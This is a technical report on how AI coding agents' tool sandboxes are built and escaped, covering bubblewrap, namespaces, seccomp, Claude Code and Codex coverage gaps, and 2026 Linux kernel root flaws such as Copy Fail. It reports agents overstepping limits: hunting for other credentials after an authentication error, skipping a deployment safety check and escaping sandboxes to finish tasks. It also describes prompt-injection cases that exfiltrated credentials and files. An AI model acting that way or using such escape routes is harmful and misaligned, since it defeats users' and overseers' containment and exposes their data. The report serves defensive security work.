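# Sandbox escape risks for the tool processes of AI agents

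## What a tool sandbox is made of and what counts as an escape

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The agent carries out the actions requested in the model's text and returns the results to the model for its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a developer's machine, where they edit files, install packages and run tests. A tool process is any program that an agent starts to do work, such as a shell command, a test run or a local tool server. A sandbox is the set of operating-system limits on what a tool process can read, write, run or contact. The host is the machine and its ordinary programs outside those limits.

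### From model output to a running program

The model emits a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool (such as the shell) and its arguments (such as a command line). The agent program parses the call, checks it against its permission rules, may ask the user for approval, and then passes the command line to a shell. The shell starts other programs, such as a test runner, a compiler or a package's install script. The permission check covered only the command line, but by the time the tests run, dozens of programs not named in it may be running. Without a sandbox, each of them runs under the developer's own account, with access to the developer's SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser profiles.

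Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but required the user to approve each write, shell command and use of the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the share at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. The 2026 article also describes a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at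 stake, so a developer on a production machine may well do better, but approval prompts are still a poor last line of defence because people refuse less often as the prompts accumulate.

A sandbox replaces most permission prompts with a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* first reported that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure security. The argument for better security is that the operating system checks what a running process does, whereas a permission rule judges the text of a command before it runs. The limit therefore holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation.

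### How a tool process comes to act against its owner

Hidden instructions are the best-known route. A language model receives its task and the accompanying material as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a README file, a web page or a tool's output as a command. This is called prompt injection. The text can also arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise of February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the theft, because the user had entered the request.

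Malicious code in a dependency or a tool can do harm even when the model does nothing wrong, because an agent that installs a package or runs a repository's tests executes code that strangers wrote. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the Claude Code documentation, lists harmful packages, compromised build scripts and prompt injection among the dangers that the sandbox should protect against.

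Trouble can also start without an attacker, when a model trying to finish its task hits a limit and looks for a way around it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another agent retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and its engineers expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes but find more of the routes that nobody thought to forbid. An agent can also do as much damage as an attacker by mistake, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy.

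The origin of an attack matters little to a sandbox's design. The defender should assume that the tool process may run any code, that whoever or whatever directs it knows the sandbox's published design, and that it can try repeatedly. A malicious package usually carries prewritten attacks, while a model can read an error message and try something else. The attacker does not initially control the kernel, the agent program, or any other process on the host.

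### The parts that Linux and macOS provide

The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, disks and network hardware for all other programs. A process can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start a program or send a packet it has to make a system call, a request that the kernel grants or refuses. Every limit in this section is a check somewhere on the path of such a request, and the process cannot skip it. But the sandbox and the host share one kernel, so a bug in any kernel code that the process can reach may undo the limits. The attack surface of a sandbox is all the code that a confined process can cause to run with more privilege than its own, and most of that code is usually in the kernel.

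In the oldest check, the kernel compares a process's numeric user ID with a file's owner and permissions. User ID 0, the administrator or root, passes nearly every comparison. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges called capabilities. CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a process configure the network, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers a wide range of operations, including mounting filesystems. An ordinary process can gain privilege by starting a setuid program, which runs with the user ID of the program file's owner, often root. A flag named no_new_privs prevents this gain in privilege for a process and all its descendants. User ID checks alone do little to contain a coding agent, because its tool process and the developer's SSH key have the same owner.

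A namespace changes what a process can name by giving it its own view of a resource such as files, processes or the network. A process in a separate mount namespace has its own file hierarchy, built from mounts, each of which attaches a directory tree at some point in the hierarchy. The home directory can be missing or read-only there without any change to the host's hierarchy. A process namespace (Linux calls it a PID namespace) hides the host's other processes. A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which a machine sends traffic to itself, so a program inside has no route to anything outside. Creating namespaces normally requires administrator privileges. An ordinary user can get these through a user namespace, and they are meant to apply only inside it.

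A seccomp filter is a list of rules that decide which system calls a process may make. It checks only the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. It cannot follow a memory address to the file name stored there, so it can block all mounting but cannot distinguish a request to open a harmless file from one to open a private key. A security module, a kernel component that checks access to objects against a policy, can make that distinction. AppArmor attaches a written policy, called a profile, to a program and identifies files by their paths. SELinux labels processes and objects and applies rules about which labels may interact. Landlock lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access before it runs something risky.

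macOS has no equivalent of Linux namespaces. Its Seatbelt sandbox enforces one profile, which states the operations a process may perform: reading and writing particular paths, opening network connections, sending messages to system services. Codex runs its commands on macOS through the program sandbox-exec with a profile that matches the mode the user has chosen, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A forbidden file stays where it was in the file hierarchy, and the kernel refuses to open it.

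### How bubblewrap and containers combine them

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that sets up namespaces, mounts and filters, then starts another program inside them. Both Claude Code and Codex use it. The rest of this report uses the example of a coding agent that has cloned an unfamiliar repository and is about to run its tests under bubblewrap.

Bubblewrap creates a new mount namespace whose root is an empty in-memory filesystem, then fills it as the agent program's arguments specify. In the example, it mounts the whole disk read-only, mounts the workspace (the folder with the cloned repository) on top as writable, and covers the folders that hold the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials with empty directories. The temporary directory is private and writable. Bubblewrap also creates a separate process namespace and an empty network namespace. It sets no_new_privs and, according to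 Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, leaves the confined process no capabilities by default. It then loads a seccomp filter, which here blocks system calls the tests don't need, such as those that mount filesystems or load kernel code, and starts the tests.

The network namespace is empty, so the tests fetch packages through a relay. The relay sends their traffic to a proxy on the host over a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine. The proxy forwards a connection only if the requested hostname matches an allowed domain.

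The details of this assembly determine whether it protects anything. Bubblewrap applies filesystem arguments in the order given, and a later mount covers an earlier one. If the agent program hid the credential folders first and mounted the disk afterwards, the second mount would expose the keys again without an error message. Bubblewrap's maintainers say that the program has no security policy of its own and that the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap", so knowing that an agent "uses bubblewrap" reveals very little about how well it is sandboxed. Google's *Sandbox2 Explained*, which documents a sandbox for individual untrusted programs, also treats the setup as part of the policy, which it defines as rules for system calls plus a namespace setup.

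A container also combines these parts. An engine such as Docker unpacks a prepared filesystem image, runs the process in its own namespaces, caps its memory and processor time, removes many capabilities and applies a default seccomp filter, plus an AppArmor or SELinux policy where the host supports one. Docker usually does this through a background service that runs as root, and bubblewrap's maintainers warn that a user with access to such tools can trivially become root on the host. A tool process that can reach Docker's control socket can do the same. All containers on a machine also share its kernel, so some operators put gVisor or a virtual machine between the container and the host kernel.

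### Four claims and the meaning of escape

The policy of the running example comes down to four claims, each of which could prove false while the other three stay true.

1. **Reading.** The test run can read the disk except for the hidden credential folders, and it cannot read the memory of host programs.
2. **Writing.** The test run can change files only in the workspace and in its private temporary directory.
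3. **Running.** Every program that the test run starts stays in the sandbox, and nothing the test run does causes code of its choosing to run on the host.
4. **Communicating.** The test run can exchange data only with parties that the user has approved, and only through the proxy.

Even a simple sandbox restriction can fail. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox uses. When a policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network limit, so what looked like the strictest possible configuration could leave the network open. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

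The claims also depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any SSH key it managed to read, and an agent with unrestricted disk access could alter a program on the host that has the network access the agent lacks. Anthropic therefore tells administrators who expand disk or network access, by adding a writable path or a broad domain, to check that the exception does not undo a restriction on the other.

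In this report, an escape is any effect outside the sandbox that whoever wrote the policy meant to prevent, whether or not the sandbox itself is broken. This definition excludes some serious harm. For example, a test run that deletes every file in the workspace has not escaped, because it had access to the workspace under the policy. A test run that reads an access token from a configuration file nobody thought to hide has not escaped either, but it escapes if it then passes the token to a stranger.

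Some escapes break the boundary, so a limit that should have stopped the process fails. A kernel bug may let the process past a check, or a mount may expose a folder that the policy was meant to hide. Other escapes go around the boundary, and the forbidden effect happens even though the kernel and the proxy enforce every rule as written. These often involve a confused deputy, a trusted program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of a less trusted one. For example, if someone mounts the D-Bus socket into the sandbox, the confined process can use D-Bus, the message system that connects Linux desktop programs, to ask the host's service manager, systemd, to run commands for it. Bubblewrap's maintainers warn about this case. A side channel also goes around the boundary, but without a deputy, by leaking information through timing or shared state instead of a permitted communication path.

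A clear example of an escape that goes around the boundary comes from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. A malicious file in a user's workspace carried hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's own file service. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs that domain to function. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic concluded. The communicating claim above is worded with such cases in mind. If it required only that data go to allowed domains, this theft would have satisfied it. A kernel patch or a corrected argument repairs a broken boundary, but preventing an escape that goes around it requires changing what the policy permits or what programs on the host will do.

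### What the built-in sandbox covers

The four claims describe one test run, but a coding agent's session contains much more. In Claude Code, the sandbox confines shell commands once the user or an administrator turns it on. It is off by default. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation.

| Part of a Claude Code session | Inside the sandbox? | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that the model requests, and their child processes | Yes | The operating system |
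| Built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files, and for web access | No | Permission rules |
| Local tool servers, hooks, language servers and small helper commands | No | They run with the user's full access |
| Commands on the user's exclusion list | No | Permission rules, then full access |
| Commands that fail in the sandbox and run again outside it | No | Approval, which depends on the permission mode |

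Tool servers here are mostly MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra functions through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Both often come from the same repositories as the code being tested.

The gaps between rows are easy to overlook. A setting that hides the SSH folder from shell commands does not restrict the agent's own file-reading tool, and the list of allowed domains does not apply to its web tool. By default, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added, and the list of allowed domains starts empty. However, they can read the entire computer, including credentials, unless the user hides particular paths. The user therefore has to configure the hidden credential folders in the running example. The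 seccomp filter, which blocks Unix sockets in Claude Code, is also an optional component there.

Depending on the settings, some commands may run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to retry it outside, and if the user already has a rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. An administrator can turn off both behaviours. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a security control should do so, since otherwise all four claims can fail to hold for a particular command even without an attack.

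Codex sets a similar boundary but has stricter defaults. By default, it runs local commands in a sandbox that limits writes to the workspace and blocks network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* stresses that git, package managers and test runners inherit these limits when Codex starts them.

Code that runs outside the sandbox can matter more than code that runs inside it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the most direct case, a repository contained a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup. Even a perfect sandbox around the tests would not have helped, because the repository's code had already run on the host. Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code wait to read such project files until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

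To put tool servers, hooks and file tools under the same limits, users can run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine, or the standalone version of Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises this for unattended work and says the shell sandbox alone is not enough there. This boundary needs wider permissions, because Claude Code cannot run inside the runtime without network access to its model provider and write access to its own configuration folder. A session that can write to that folder may plant a hook or a tool server that runs unconfined the next time the user starts the agent normally. Anthropic tells users to deny writes to the paths that would allow this and to review the remaining writable paths after every unattended run.

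## Bugs in the shared kernel

The limits that bubblewrap sets exist only as records in the kernel's memory. For each process, the kernel stores a user ID, capabilities, namespaces and any seccomp filter or profile, and a confined process cannot edit these records directly. But if a bug lets the process make the kernel overwrite its own memory, the process may be able to change its user ID to 0 and give itself the capabilities of the host's administrator. The kernel would still run every check, but the checks would pass because they compare each request with the altered record. Such a bug can make all four claims about the test run false at once, even if the policy contains no mistake.

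### When a kernel bug matters

A kernel bug endangers a sandbox only if the kernel version contains the bug, the confined process can reach the flawed code, and the host is still running without the fix.

The first condition depends on the kernel's history. Copy Fail, the best-known kernel flaw of 2026, dates from a 2017 change, so Ubuntu's older 4.4 kernels never had it. Recent updates can also introduce a bug. Hive Pro's *Bad Epoll* describes a flaw that affects the main kernel line from version 6.4 onward and two older branches, where maintenance releases 5.15.209 and 6.1.175 introduced it.

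Which kernel flaws a sandboxed process can reach depends on the machine's configuration and on the sandbox. The kernel contains code for hundreds of devices and protocols, much of it in modules that load only on request. In September 2026 the researcher Asim Manizada published exploits for four flaws that each let a local user become root. According to The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026), an ordinary user can reach three of them only where the system allows unprivileged user namespaces, and the fourth only where the module for the SCTP network protocol is available. User namespaces also let ordinary users reach CVE-2026-23111. Administrators cannot block access to Bad Epoll in the same way, because it is in epoll, the mechanism through which programs wait for input from many sources, and epoll cannot be turned off. An empty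 network namespace offers only limited protection, because the process can still call much of the kernel's networking code.

The third condition is easy to misjudge. Distributions add fixes to their own kernels under their own version numbers, so comparing those numbers with the main project's can make a fixed kernel look vulnerable or a vulnerable one look fixed. An installed fix also has no effect until the machine restarts with the new kernel, unless the vendor offers live patching. Stanescu (2026) notes in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that Ubuntu's automatic updates install a fix within a day of its release but leave the restart to the user.

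### Corrupted memory and false assumptions

Many kernel exploits rely on memory corruption, in which the kernel writes past the end of a buffer or keeps using memory after freeing it. Bad Epoll is a bug of the second kind. One part of the kernel frees a structure while another part, running at the same time, is still using it. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to win the race between the two parts and influence what the kernel puts in the freed memory. The details vary between kernel builds, and a failed attempt can crash the machine. Both problems affect Manizada's exploits.

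In a logic error, the kernel runs as written, but its code rests on a false assumption, such as who owns a piece of data. Exploiting one need not involve winning a race or guessing a memory layout. According to the Copy Fail website, copy.fail, a typical local root exploit succeeds in 30 to 80% of attempts, while the Copy Fail exploit succeeds in 100%, using the same script on four distributions. The comparison comes from the bug's discoverers and names no particular rival exploit, but its direction is plausible. This difference matters for agents because a tool process can try repeatedly. A crash ends the session and leaves traces in the logs, whereas a failed attempt to exploit a logic error may leave the machine running normally.

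### Copy Fail

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) disclosed a kernel flaw (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026 on behalf of a research team at the security firm Theori. The flaw let any local user write four chosen bytes into the page cache of any file they could read.

The page cache is the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents. When a program reads a file or starts another program, the kernel normally serves the contents from this copy instead of the disk. The whole machine uses one copy, which saves a lot of memory. If ten containers use the same image, they share its cached pages, and the host and a sandbox share one cached copy of any file they can both see. A mount namespace controls which files a process can reach by path, but it does not duplicate their contents.

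The bug was in AF_ALG, a type of socket that ordinary programs use to have the kernel encrypt data. In 2017 kernel developers made it faster by processing data in place, using the same memory for input and output. The code treated all of that memory as writable, but it could include cached pages of a file that the caller had permission only to read. One algorithm used a few bytes beyond its proper output as scratch space, and so could write to those pages. File permissions and read-only mounts didn't stop the write, because the process never opened the file for writing. The fix reversed the 2017 change and separated input from output, so the kernel now writes only to the caller's own buffer. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* suggests that the flaw lasted nine years because reviewers of this code look mainly for cryptographic weaknesses rather than checking where memory comes from.

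A process in a container needed no extra privileges for the attack, only the ability to create an AF_ALG socket, which Docker's default profiles allowed until the company changed them in response (Docker, 2026). The altered pages were visible to the host and to every other container that used the same file. At first, there was less evidence that an attacker could take over the host completely from inside a container. Theori's public exploit gave a local user root, and Ubuntu wrote in its first advisory only that the flaw "may facilitate container escape scenarios" and that nobody had yet published an exploit for that. The difference between altering those pages and taking over the host matters little for a sandbox policy, because changing what a host program reads is already an escape.

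The running example would have been less safe than a container in one respect. Its policy mounts the whole disk read-only, so the test run can read the host's own programs, and Copy Fail let a process change the in-memory copy of any file it could read. The no_new_privs flag would have kept the test run from gaining root through an altered setuid program, but it would not have protected the developer, who might run the same program outside the sandbox a minute later. The change would also have been hard to find afterwards, because the kernel never wrote it to disk. A restart removed it, and the disk still held the original file. A checksum tool on the live system could detect the change only while the altered page was still in memory.

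The discoverers of Copy Fail consider it "far less urgent" on a single-user laptop than on build servers that run untrusted code. But a laptop is effectively such a build server when an agent runs an unfamiliar repository's tests on it. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, cited by InfoQ, lists AI agents' sandboxes, build servers and shared container clusters as the three most exposed kinds of system.

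Theori found the bug with the help of AI. Its researcher Taeyang Lee had noticed that the encryption code could receive pages from the page cache, and suspected that mistakes about the origin of such memory were an under-explored source of bugs. Following this lead, the company's AI tool, Xint Code, searched the kernel's whole cryptography directory in about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most serious finding. According to InfoQ, kernel maintainers told Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who found five kernel flaws with Claude Code, that they now receive five to ten valid AI-generated reports a day.

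### The flaws that followed

The table lists publicly named or widely reported kernel flaws of 2026, roughly in order of disclosure. Its first ten rows draw mainly on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*. The later rows, from August to November, come from several reports:

- OVSwrap, from Gayathri G (2026), in *CVE-2026-64531*
- the flaw in bridge filtering, from The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026)
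- the October flaw from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports security bugs, from Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*
- the TCP flaw, from The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026)
- NFS2ROOT, from OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026)

"Public exploit" means that anyone can obtain working attack code, whether or not attackers have used it.

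| Name | Kernel subsystem | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Cryptographic sockets | Known attacks |
| Dirty Frag | IPsec decryption and the RxRPC protocol | Public exploit |
| Fragnesia | IPsec over TCP | Public exploit |
| Dirty Decrypt | RxRPC | Public exploit |
| PinTheft | RDS protocol | Public exploit |
| DirtyClone | Network packet buffers | Public exploit |
| CIFSwitch | Windows-style file sharing | Public exploit |
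| pedit COW | Traffic control | Public exploit |
| Bad Epoll | Event notification | Public exploit; conflicting reports of attacks |
| Januscape | KVM, which runs virtual machines | Public exploit |
| OVSwrap | Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch | Public exploit |
| CVE-2026-53266 | Filtering on network bridges | Known attacks |
| DirtyAH6, TUNderflow, PPPoEject, DiagSpill | IPsec, virtual network devices, PPPoE, SCTP | Public exploits |
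| ZDI-CAN-33367 | Networking stack | Public exploit before any merged fix |
| CVE-2026-98432 | TCP connection setup | Anthropic's model wrote an exploit |
| NFS2ROOT | Network file server | OpenSec's AI system built an exploit |

The two entries marked "known attacks" are on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Bad Epoll, the university's tracker records active exploitation, while Hive Pro found no confirmed case. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a successful kernel attack can hide its own traces. The danger can also be overstated. Rice, writing for the security firm VulnCheck, warns that a wave of AI-generated disclosures and recycled exploits after Copy Fail made the danger look larger than it was.

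At least five rows repeat Copy Fail's mistake, in which the kernel writes into a cached file page that the caller may only read. Dirty Frag does this in two other subsystems, so blocking the vulnerable cryptographic module did not protect against it. Fragnesia arose because the kernel lost a marker for shared memory when it merged network buffers, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026). The bridge-filtering flaw could also write into a file's page, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026). The Zero Day Initiative's flaw was in a code path that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. Each fix closed one path to the same mistake, so defenders should expect more flaws of this kind.

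The last two rows are attacks over the network, which matter less for the running example with its empty network namespace.

### How long a host stays exposed

Once an exploit is public, anyone who can run code on the host can use it until the host restarts with a fixed kernel. The length of this window depends mostly on four dates.

| Event | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in the main kernel | 1 April | After disclosure |
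| Public disclosure | 29 April | 7 May |
| Public exploit | 29 April | 7 May |
| Distribution's fix | RHEL 9: 4 May; Ubuntu: 19 May | AlmaLinux: 8 May |
| Days from exploit to fix | RHEL 9: 5; Ubuntu: 20 | AlmaLinux: 1 |

The fix for Copy Fail was in the main kernel for 28 days before the disclosure. The discoverers say they waited so that distributions could prepare, and that the major patched builds were ready when they published. But according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the company learned of the flaw on 22 April, rated it moderate, and made it urgent only when the exploit appeared a week later. CISA reported attacks on 1 May, three days before Red Hat's first fix.

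On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu released a stopgap that disabled the vulnerable module. This removed the second condition, reach, on machines that installed the stopgap and unloaded the module. The kernel fix took longer. Ubuntu's developers brought their release cycle forward to 3 May, according to Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026), and announced the repaired kernel on 19 May in Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026).

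Dirty Frag's disclosure went worse, but the wait for a fix on AlmaLinux was shorter. A third party broke the agreed secrecy, so the details came out before there was a fix or a CVE number (the public identifier of a known flaw). AlmaLinux had test kernels the same day and released the fix the next. On 8 May, Tok (2026) reported in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* that other distributions were still building theirs. Tok also noted that scanners searching for CVE numbers could not have found the problem at first.

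A host's maintenance schedule adds to the vendor's delay. If a team restarts its RHEL 9 build servers only every 30 days, even in emergencies, a fix that arrives at a random point in the cycle waits 15 days on average and 30 at most. For Copy Fail, this extends the window from 5 days to about 20 on average and 35 at most, so faster restarts would have helped this team more than a faster vendor fix.

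Good coordination can eliminate the vendor's share of the exposure time. Manizada reported the four flaws in mid-July and held back the exploits until 18 September, when the main kernel project had released all the fixes. In October, by contrast, the Zero Day Initiative's report reached public mailing lists with a working exploit before any fix had been merged, and on 23 October AlmaLinux was still testing its repaired kernels. Exposure may begin even before an exploit is published, because a skilled reader can use any published fix to locate the bug. In September, *Патчи уже есть, эксплойты тоже* (Antipov, 2026) reported the release of root exploits for 18 kernel flaws that already had patches.

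### The triage of July 2026

The number of kernel CVEs is a poor measure of danger, though it looks even more alarming than the table. The kernel project published 432 CVEs between 19 and 20 July 2026, according to *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Schaumann, 2026), a post to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The kernel runs in everything from watches to supercomputers, and its security team assigns a CVE whenever it cannot rule out that a bug is a vulnerability, as Wheeler (2026) explained in the same thread.

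In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used Anthropic's models to try to find out how many of the 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July mattered. A cheap model read the descriptions and set aside 214. The next stage dropped 204 more based on the code changes. Stronger models then analysed the remaining 63 in depth, discarded 36, and tried to refute their own findings on the last 27. Nine were still rated serious. The work cost about $192, and the later stages corrected earlier errors, including the rating of two bugs as ways to gain root access.

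None of the 481 called for an emergency patch on ordinary machines, though nine did on machines with particular hardware or services, such as an iSCSI storage server. One of the nine, CVE-2026-63795, is relevant to coding agents because any local user may be able to exploit it on a machine that has mounted a folder through the 9p file-sharing protocol. Such mounts are common in virtual machines and in WSL, the Linux environment on Windows that many developers use.

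This is good evidence against treating every kernel CVE as a crisis, but it is less reassuring for a host that runs untrusted code. The models dismissed some flaws partly because a fix existed in the main kernel, including Januscape, which they described as a real memory error on the host with potential for escalation. Copy Fail would have fit the same description in mid-April, when its fix was two weeks old and Red Hat had not yet heard of it. The models also set aside two bugs reachable in a default configuration because they did not rate either as able to lead to full root access. The triage covers only one month, so it leaves out the bridge-filtering flaw, which is on CISA's September list but received its CVE on 25 June, six days before the batch began.

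Severity scores also don't reliably show which kernel flaws matter most. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, a value so common among kernel CVEs that Alsawaf cites it as an example of this problem. Mascellino reports that the security firm Sysdig recommends ranking flaws by the components a machine actually runs. For a tool sandbox, the equivalent is to rank them by what the confined process can reach. Flaws that only local users can exploit should rank higher there than in general triage, because a sandbox puts unfamiliar code in the position of a local user.

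Alsawaf's advice to patch on the normal cycle is therefore sound for most of the 481, if the cycle is short. Leaving out Januscape, the bridge-filtering flaw and the two network attacks, the table contains fifteen flaws with public exploits for local root, all disclosed in the 25 weeks from 29 April to 21 October, or about one every twelve days. Many of them would not have met the first or second condition on a given host, and for some the fix was available weeks before the exploit. But a host that restarts once a month has to be lucky in this way repeatedly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, argued more broadly in the thread that companies have neglected software updates on all their systems, and that the kernel is no special case (Greg KH, 2026).

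## User namespaces: isolation that exposes more of the kernel

Bubblewrap runs under the developer's account, so it first creates a user namespace to get the privileges it needs to create the other namespaces. Since Linux 3.8, any ordinary program, including a malicious one, can do the same and reach kernel code that previously only administrators could use.

### How the kernel limits the inner administrator

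The Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)* sets out the rules. Suppose the developer's account has user ID 1000.

1. A program running as user 1000 asks the kernel for a new user namespace. The kernel records user 1000 as its owner.
2. The process enters the namespace with a full set of capabilities there and has none outside.
3. The program writes an identity map, which it can do only once. Without outside privileges it can map only its own ID, so it maps 1000 outside to 0 inside and now appears to itself as root.
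4. The process creates further namespaces, for example for mounts and the network. The kernel records that each of these belongs to the new user namespace.

When the process later attempts a privileged operation, the kernel checks whether it has the required capability in the user namespace that owns the affected object. For example, if the process has created its own hostname namespace, it can change the hostname there without affecting anything outside. If it still shares the host's hostname, the kernel refuses the change because the host's initial user namespace owns that hostname, and the process has no capabilities there.

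For files, the kernel translates user IDs back to their host values before it compares them. The process in the example therefore gets these results:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's SSH key, owned by user 1000 | Allowed | On the host, the process is also user 1000 |
| Read the host's password hashes, owned by user 0 | Refused | The map has no entry for the host's user 0, so the inner capabilities don't cover the file |
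| Configure its own network namespace | Allowed | Its user namespace owns the network namespace |
| Mount an in-memory filesystem in its own mount namespace | Allowed | Its user namespace owns the mount namespace |
| Mount a disk, set the clock or load a kernel module | Refused | These need capabilities in the initial user namespace |

The inner root is therefore no administrator of the host, but it can still read the SSH key unless bubblewrap hides the folder.

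Some older kernel code assumed that only an administrator could leave a group. Before Linux 3.19, however, any user could create a namespace and leave a group inside it. This gave the user access to any file whose permissions granted that group less than everyone else. The fix made an unprivileged process give up the ability to change groups before it can map group IDs into the namespace.

### Code that once only administrators could reach

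A process that configures its private network namespace runs the same kernel code as an administrator who configures the host's network. The ownership checks keep the effects inside the namespace only if that code is correct, and a memory error in it can affect the whole machine.

One such error, CVE-2026-23111, was in nf_tables, the kernel's packet filter, which a process can configure only with the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN. When a change to the filter fails partway, the kernel has to restore the entries it has already deactivated. According to *CVE-2026-23111* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an inverted check made the kernel skip some of these entries. The kernel's count of references to a group of rules then fell too low, so it could free the group while other entries still pointed to it. The fix removed a single negation from the check. To exploit the flaw, an unprivileged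 attacker needed permission to create user namespaces on a vulnerable kernel with nf_tables.

The main kernel project released the fix on 5 February 2026, and two public exploits followed, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. FuzzingLabs published one for Red Hat's RHEL 10 on 16 April. On 8 June, Exodus Intelligence described another that worked on Debian and Ubuntu and could break out of a container. There were no public reports of attacks at that point.

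Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23111* describes access through user namespaces as "the paranoid scenario". That scenario is normal for a coding agent, because most desktop distributions enable both features and the agent runs code written by strangers. Red Hat released its fix for the extended-support branch of RHEL 10.0 on 27 April, 81 days after the main project's fix and 11 days after the first public exploit.

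The running example may be exposed to such a flaw even though bubblewrap leaves the test run no capabilities. If the test run can create another user namespace, it gets a full set of capabilities in that namespace. The no_new_privs flag doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a process from gaining privilege by starting another program. The empty network namespace doesn't help either, since the process can create a second network namespace that it controls.

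Some of the exposed code is much older than user namespaces. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes CVE-2025-38617, a flaw in the code for raw network packets that dates from 2005. A local user needed only one capability, which a user namespace supplies, to exploit it, gain root and escape a container.

According to the most cited estimate, 44% of the exploits seen by Google required unprivileged user namespaces. John Johansen, AppArmor's maintainer, added the figure to the project's wiki on 31 August 2023, in *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (Johansen, 2023). *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) repeated it for Canonical that October. Both link to a post by Google (2023) about its reward programme for kernel exploits, but the post does not contain the figure. It reports that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, a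 newer kernel interface for input and output.

The 44% may come from the public spreadsheet of submissions that the post links to. It cannot be a share of the 42 exploits in the title of Koczka (2023), *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, because 18 of 42 is 43% and 19 of 42 is 45%.

There seems to be no newer percentage, but Google's later rewards suggest that exploits are harder to produce without user namespaces. In about 2024, its successor programme, kernelCTF, offered a base reward of $21,337, plus a $20,000 bonus if the exploit didn't use them. Blocking user namespaces would not necessarily stop 44% of attacks. Researchers competing for a reward use whatever features are available, and the same estimate implies that more than half of the exploits didn't need user namespaces.

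### Switching the feature off

An administrator can stop ordinary users from creating any user namespaces. Debian recommends setting the permitted number per user to zero. This removes reach, the second of the three conditions for a kernel escape, for every flaw that depends on the feature. But it also breaks desktop environments, container software and Flatpak, a system for distributing and sandboxing desktop programs. Canonical therefore describes the global switch as an emergency measure in Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*.

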